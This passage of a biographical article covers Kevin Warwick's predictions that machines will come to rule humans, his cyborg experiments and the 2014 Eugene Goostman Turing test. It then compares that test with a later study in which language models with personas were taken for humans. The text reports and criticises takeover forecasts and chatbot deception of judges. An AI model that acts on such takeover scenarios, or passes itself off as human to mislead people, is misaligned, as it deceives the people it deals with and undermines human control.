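According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (1997), Warwick proposed an urgent anti-proliferation treaty. A treaty suits the military example, since an agreement between rivals could remove the pressure to automate. But it would be difficult to enforce, because software is easier to copy and hide than a missile. It is also hard to reconcile with his talk of an inevitable end to human rule, since a treaty would be pointless if nothing could prevent that outcome. John Durant, who reviewed the book for the New Statesman, wondered why Warwick continued his cybernetics research if he believed his own thesis.

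### The Seven Dwarfs

Warwick drew on some of that research as evidence. The Seven Dwarfs were small wheeled robots at Reading that navigated by ultrasound. They learned to avoid obstacles and looked for a charging station when they needed one. Later versions exchanged simple signals and moved in groups, and the researchers improved them over several generations by imitating natural evolution.

In the best-known test, a robot in Reading learned to move around inside a pen, then trained another robot in Buffalo, New York, over the internet to move the same way. Guinness listed the test as a first. In *Professor cyborg*, a 1999 Salon interview, Warwick laughed about the record and called the test "a fairly simple demonstration" that robots learn and adapt.

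That description is fair. The test showed that a robot can learn behaviour from experience, without a programmer specifying each movement, and can then pass it to another robot. Passing on skills like this is an advantage over humans, who each have to learn to walk. However, although the robot worked out how to avoid walls, the researchers had chosen that task and decided what counted as success.

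The publishers of *March of the Machines* claimed much more. In 1997 the first publisher credited Warwick with robots that had the brain power of a wasp, although a wasp can fly, hunt and build a nest. The publisher of the 2004 edition wrote that his robots "behave as they wish with regard to human beings". Warwick could get carried away as well. He suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing in the first game that it was the better player. Durant could not tell how seriously Warwick meant this.

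Andrew liked the Reading robots and thought that building them taught researchers things a computer simulation would miss, because simulations tend to leave out real-world irregularities. But he wrote of an "enormous gulf" between the Seven Dwarfs and any machine that might challenge humans. The robots were weak evidence for Warwick's conclusion, though they could illustrate his argument.

### Upgrading humans

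Donaldson finally replied to Warwick that people would link themselves to computers and so stay on more equal terms with them. In Grigg's account, Warwick then believed that the machines would take over first. By October 1999 he had made the link his main hope, and he told Salon that connecting machine intelligence to the human brain was "a race against time". A lecture announcement from BCS Edinburgh (2001) later described physically joining human and machine as a way for people to stay in control, however intelligent machines became.

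In between, he published *QI: The Quest for Intelligence*. According to the review *Slaves of the machines* (Times Higher Education, 2000), he attacked IQ tests in the book as little more than cultural quizzes. He reported that students at Reading who watched the daytime television show *Richard and Judy* before a test did better than those who had been reading. He proposed replacing the single score with a view of intelligence as having many dimensions, which people could measure according to their own priorities. He still concluded that humans would "die by the sword in the hands of robots" unless they became cyborgs.

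These two ideas are hard to reconcile. If intelligence has many dimensions and people may weight them as they like, a machine can be far ahead of humans on some and behind on others. There may then be no single answer to whether machines or humans are more intelligent, and so no way to predict from intelligence alone which will rule.

*I, Cyborg* presented Warwick's own implants as the first practical steps towards avoiding human obsolescence. Otto (2008), in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, contrasted the "rather mundane" results of those experiments with the dreams that Warwick attached to them. Otto accepted that the research might help disabled people, but could not see how an ultrasonic sense would lead to better memory or thinking in many dimensions.

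Warwick often cites computers' ability to work in many dimensions. He told the Archives of IT that computers deal with information in hundreds of dimensions, and that people who could think like this might travel through space in ways they now cannot. This seems confused, because a computer working in 100 dimensions is handling lists of 100 numbers, and doing that would not create any new directions to travel in.

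Enhancement may also not keep humans in charge. Warwick told Salon that someone linked to a machine becomes something different, and that "your values and judgment will change". If so, the cyborgs who stayed in control might not want what humans want now. By his own reasoning, they would also rule everyone without an implant, and he accepted this. In Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, he predicted that people without implants would become "some sort of subspecies", like cows today. He told Imanol R.H. that he saw nothing bad in a society split between cyborgs and the humans they left behind.

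He was less optimistic about it later. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah (2015) wrote that if machine intelligence escapes human control, either humans become cyborgs or machines take over, and neither would be good for ordinary people. In 2019 he told OpenMind that he expected societies to exploit the resulting inequality for money and political power. Enhancement might save only the people who get it, rather than humanity as a whole.

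His view of the machines themselves had barely changed. He told OpenMind that if AI reached the human level, it would "shoot ahead" within a few years and might not put up with humans who made stupid decisions. A news search on his name found no statement from 2023 to 2026, so his view of the latest systems is unclear.

### The forecasts

Warwick dated his predictions, so readers can check them. The 1997 predictions come from the publisher's promotional copy for *March of the Machines*, but Bishop recalls the same progression from insect to cat in the book itself.

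| Year | Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats within five years | 2002 | Missed |
| 1997 | Robots that could be as intelligent as humans in ten years | 2007 | Missed |
| 1997 | Robots more intelligent than humans in 10 to 50 years | 2007–2047 | Open, and partly met |
| 1999 | Computers with at least roughly human brain power in 20 to 30 years | 2019–2029 | Met for much mental work |
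| 2013 | A robot brain the size of a human one in perhaps 10 to 15 years | 2023–2028 | Not met by 2019, when Warwick was asked |

In 2002 no robot could do what a cat does, such as jump onto a fence, catch a mouse and find its way around a strange garden. Warwick was also wrong to expect machines to match insects first, then cats, then humans. Software matched people at mathematics, programming and conversation before any robot had a cat's all-round competence in the physical world. In a 2014 article for Vice, Martin Robbins listed these predictions among the "extravagant claims" that had damaged the reputation of robotics, which was a fair criticism of the one about cats.

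The long-range forecast looks much better now than it did then. Its 40-year window is generous and has two decades left. No machine with a body has yet surpassed humans in general, but Warwick used "robot" and "machine" interchangeably and included computer networks, so software counts. The best AI systems of late 2026 are ahead of nearly everyone at mathematics and much programming. Whether that makes them more intelligent than humans depends on how one weighs different abilities, a difficulty Warwick himself raised in *QI*.

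Companies and governments still own and direct these systems. This is only weak evidence against Warwick's claim that the more intelligent party rules, because the machines' lead is recent and covers only some kinds of intelligence.

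## Public lectures, the 2014 Turing test and honours

In December 2000, Warwick gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a series for young people that Michael Faraday started in 1825. His five lectures were titled *The Rise of the Robots*. According to Windfall Films' *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*, the Channel 4 version began with androids, robots in human form, and addressed whether machines would leave humans behind as they improved.

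### The protest against the Christmas Lectures

The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, which called itself Britain's largest and oldest AI society, objected to the choice of speaker. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, written on behalf of the society's committee, Colton (2000) called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to foretell the future much as an astrologer uses astronomy. He put Roger Penrose in the same group for predicting that computers would never be intelligent.

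The committee's main reason was that Warwick's opinions were far from those of most AI researchers. It argued that he could not speak for the subject and that the lectures would give his predictions credibility with children. Colton also complained that a badge would have done the same job as the 1998 chip, and that the experiment trivialised serious implants such as pacemakers. He said the committee wanted a reasoned debate and did not want to silence Warwick. Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reported that members had considered complaining to the advertising regulator because the Royal Institution had described Warwick as an AI expert. They decided against it.

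Warwick replied that the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science". Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, said the institution had received 28 complaints, several remarkably similar. He called Warwick a respected academic and a good communicator, and said the lectures were not a showcase for his research. The following month, Rayner (2001) wrote in a letter, *A Christmas cheer*, that he had taken his youngest son to every lecture and found them balanced and thought-provoking.

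Colton was right about the chip, but his case against the lectures was weaker because he wrote before Warwick had given them and admitted that Warwick probably would not tell the children they would end up as slaves of robots. Rayner was only one parent, but he had heard the lectures. Winter's reply didn't address the complaint about expertise, since a good communicator can still misrepresent a field. The committee preferred not to make long-term predictions, so readers learned that most researchers disagreed with Warwick but not why.

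### Schools, the press and "Captain Cyborg"

Warwick's work with schools was less controversial. In 2000 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research in Britain, gave him an award for a Schools Robot League. In 2007 it paid for *Androids Advance*, in which 16 school teams designed a humanoid robot that had to dance and then complete an assault course. The final was at the Science Museum in London. A magazine sold the parts for Cybot, a home-built version of the Seven Dwarfs. In 2005 some members of Parliament put down a motion congratulating him on attracting students to science.

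He was also good at producing stories that newspapers wanted. Times Higher Education mentioned Gershwyn, a program that mixed its own pop music, and Hissing Sid, a robot cat that British Airways refused to let on a flight. It also noted that a Royal Institution pamphlet quoted Gillian Anderson, an actress from *The X-Files*, calling him "Britain's leading prophet of the robot age". *Short Cuts*, in the London Review of Books, observed that *I, Cyborg* carefully listed his media appearances, and that he openly acknowledged criticism of his appetite for them.

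The Register, a British technology news site that regularly mocked Warwick, nicknamed him "Captain Cyborg" before his nerve implant of March 2002. Techdirt's blog post *The Cyborg Family* (February 2002) used the name and attributed it to his constant wish to put microchips in himself.

### A tracking implant for a child

The most serious dispute over Warwick's public role began in September 2002, a month after a man murdered two ten-year-old girls in the village of Soham. The parents of an 11-year-old girl in Reading wanted her to have an implant that would show where she was if anyone abducted her, and Warwick agreed to help. Wilson (2002), in *Girl to get tracker implant to ease parents' fears*, reported that the device would send a signal through a mobile phone network to a computer, which would mark her position on a map.

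Warwick expected her to have it within months, although he had not found a way to recharge the battery or decided whether the device should transmit all the time. Out-Law's *Girl to be chipped with tracking device* quotes The Register's objection that an invisible implant with satellite positioning, a phone and a long-lasting battery would make its inventor a fortune "if it existed". The price of around £20 given in Community Care's *Tracking device implant criticised* was another warning sign, because it is plausible for a passive identity chip like the one Warwick had worn but not for a miniature phone.

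Children's charities had other objections. Tink Palmer of Barnardo's worried about the psychological effect on the girl and thought abusers might use the signal to find her. The Children's Society said the plan avoided the real issue of giving children a safe environment to grow up in. Techdirt's *Chipping A Child Is Assault* (2002) reported an electronics expert's view that the operation would be an assault, because it had no medical value and a child could not properly consent to it.

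The girl had said she would feel much safer with the implant. She eventually withdrew because of the media attention, and the operation never took place.

In 2008 Warwick was still arguing that a tracking implant could save an abducted child's life, save police time and spare parents anguish. He compared it to vaccination. If society accepts injecting children with substances that have side effects and that nobody fully understands, he asked, why not give them an implant to keep them safe?

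The comparison with vaccination is poor. Researchers test vaccines in large trials before doctors give them to children, but nobody had shown that the implant would work at all. Vaccines also prevent diseases that would otherwise be common, whereas abduction by a stranger is very rare. An abductor who knew about the implant could cut it out. Unlike a vaccine, the implant would also let parents track their child for years. Warwick asked in the same article what rights the children had, but he did not answer.

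### What it means to pass the Turing test

Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker, proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" In the three-party version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then decides which is which. In a simpler two-party version, the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and decides whether it is human.

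Turing did not say how many interrogators the test needs or what score counts as a pass. He only predicted that by about 2000, some fifty years later, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes. Walsh (2017), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, notes that many people have taken this prediction as a rule that a machine passes if it deceives 30% of the judges in five minutes.

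The 30% figure is also too low for a three-party test. Judges who must pick one party as the human, but cannot tell the two apart, will pick the machine half the time. If they pick it only 30% of the time, they still identify the human in seven games out of ten. Walsh recommends a pass mark of 50% for this version, which at least means that the judges do no better than guessing.

### Reading in 2008 and the Royal Society in 2014

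Warwick helped to organise the 2008 Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, at Reading. The winning program, Elbot, deceived 3 of 12 interrogators, and deceiving a fourth would have raised its score to 33%. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler, 2009) described Elbot's result as the record at the time.

In 2012 Warwick and Huma Shah, who studies conversation between people and machines, organised Turing tests at Bletchley Park, where Turing had broken German codes. Warwick was one of the hidden humans. A program named Eugene Goostman convinced 29.17% of the judges that it was human, according to the organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*.

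Eugene did slightly better two years later, when Shah and Warwick held a larger series of tests at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, finishing on the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. Each of 30 judges had five five-minute sessions, talking to a human and a chatbot on a split screen, for a total of 150 tests and 300 conversations. John Barnden, a computer scientist from the University of Birmingham, adjudicated.

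Eugene simulated a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine and deceived 10 of the 30 judges. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30%, so nine would not have been enough. Warwick said in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that "Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time".

Walsh reproduces one of the conversations that deceived a judge. Eugene opened by passing on greetings from its guinea pig, Bill. When the judge asked whether Bill was male or female, Eugene told her to ask Bill. It refused to discuss the weather. When she asked what it would like to talk about, it said it didn't know and invited her to talk about herself.

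Evasion did not always work. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the judges, recalled in Communications of the ACM that another chatbot gave itself away by mentioning "my makers". When he asked for its favourite memory, it replied, "I favor complete impartiality." Mols (2014) identified this chatbot as Elbot, the 2008 winner, in *Chattbot Eugene passes Turing Test*.

### The objections to Eugene's pass

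Many critics objected to Eugene's character because it let judges attribute bad English, ignorance or sudden changes of subject to his being a foreign child. Walsh argued that this broke the terms of the game, since Turing had written about imitating an adult. Eugene's main developer, Vladimir Veselov, openly said that the boy's age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Warwick later said in Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* that Eugene's light-hearted, idiosyncratic answers and humanlike errors had deceived the judges, which he found impressive. He was probably right about the cause, but his explanation strengthens the objection, because the character made the program's weaknesses look like evidence that it was human.

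The organisers' best defence was the test's format. Warwick anticipated the objection that other programs had already passed, and replied that this event had run more simultaneous comparisons than any before it and had not restricted the topics. Walsh, though critical, agreed that the result was arguably the first claimed pass in a test close to Turing's own design. But following that design closely does not justify the pass mark, which the organisers had taken from a forecast.

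Thirty judges are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 10 of 30 deceived, the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of sampling uncertainty, runs from about 19% to 51%. Eugene may therefore have been no better than in 2012, when it "failed" with 29%.

The definition of a deceived judge also matters. *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah's paper on the transcripts, described the deceived judges as unable to say for certain which partner was the machine, so a judge who was merely unsure counts as deceived. This fits Turing's wording, since an unsure judge has not made the right identification, but not the university's announcement that Eugene had convinced a third of the judges that it was human.

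The publicity made this worse. The university first called Eugene a "supercomputer", later corrected to "computer programme". Veselov said that it was no leap forward for artificial intelligence, according to Russoft's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014). In the same announcement, Warwick warned that programs able to pose as people would be useful to criminals, a warning that deserved more attention than the claimed milestone.

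The organisers' side later described the result more carefully. Shah (2016), in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*, introduced the book she wrote with Warwick, *Turing's Imitation Game*, which draws on experiments with more than 80 judges and 70 hidden humans. A post on the blog of its publisher, Cambridge University Press, accepts that the 2014 result was not a pass "in the sense that Turing would have envisaged". It adds that judges sometimes mistook humans for machines and then asked whether the humans had been told to act like machines, although the organisers had asked the humans to be themselves.

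### A more demanding test

A much stronger result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego first reported a large three-party test. They formally published it the following year as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator had up to five minutes with both partners on a split screen, then chose which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained for analysis.

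The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, both large language models, which learn to write from vast amounts of text. As a check on the interrogators, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some versions of the language models received only minimal instructions, while others also had to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

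| Program | Test | Share of judgements in the machine's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Elbot | Reading, 2008 | 25% |
| Eugene Goostman | Bletchley Park, 2012 | 29% |
| Eugene Goostman | Royal Society, 2014 | 33% |
| ELIZA | Jones and Bergen | 23% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | Jones and Bergen | 36% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | Jones and Bergen | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, with persona | Jones and Bergen | 73% |

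Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the actual person, to be the human in 185 of 254 games. Its score was significantly above 50% in both groups of participants. Jones and Bergen also ran 396 games of 15 minutes to address the objection that five minutes is too short. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in those games, also reached at least 50%.

The scores from different events are only roughly comparable, because the judges and the scoring differed, but they still show that reaching 30% proves little. GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions would have passed by the 2014 standard, even though interrogators correctly identified the human in 64% of its games. ELIZA reached 27% with the online participants, not far below Eugene's score at the Royal Society.

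GPT-4.5 also needed a persona, so the objection to Eugene's character partly applies to this test. But GPT-4.5's persona resembled many of the people it was competing against and did not depend on poor English to excuse its mistakes. The interrogators made the test easier for the machines by choosing small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen themselves question how well the test measures intelligence. It is better evidence that a machine can stand in for a person in a short conversation, a danger Warwick had warned about in 2014.

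### Medals and honorary degrees

Warwick's main awards recognise different parts of his career. The Mountbatten Medal has the closest connection to his public work.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Millennium Award | EPSRC | His Schools Robot League |
| 2004 | Achievement Medal | Institution of Electrical Engineers, now part of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) | Distinguished achievement in engineering |
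| 2008 | Mountbatten Medal | IET | Promoting electronics or information technology and their use |
| 2011 | Ellison-Cliffe Medal | Royal Society of Medicine | The contribution of fundamental science to medicine |

Biographies usually call the 2004 award the IET Achievement Medal, but the IET was formed only in 2006. The Ellison-Cliffe Medal comes with a lecture, which Warwick gave in October 2011. These honours show that engineers and doctors valued his work, despite the objections from AI researchers. None of them was for his prediction that machines will come to rule humans.

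He also has ten honorary doctorates, four more than Reading counted when he left in 2013. Eight are from British universities: Aston, Coventry, Robert Gordon, Bradford, Bedfordshire, Portsmouth, Kingston and Edinburgh Napier. The other two are from Ss. Cyril and Methodius University in Skopje and Galgotias University in India. The Register reported one of his honorary degrees in 2012 under a headline that called him "Captain Cyborg".
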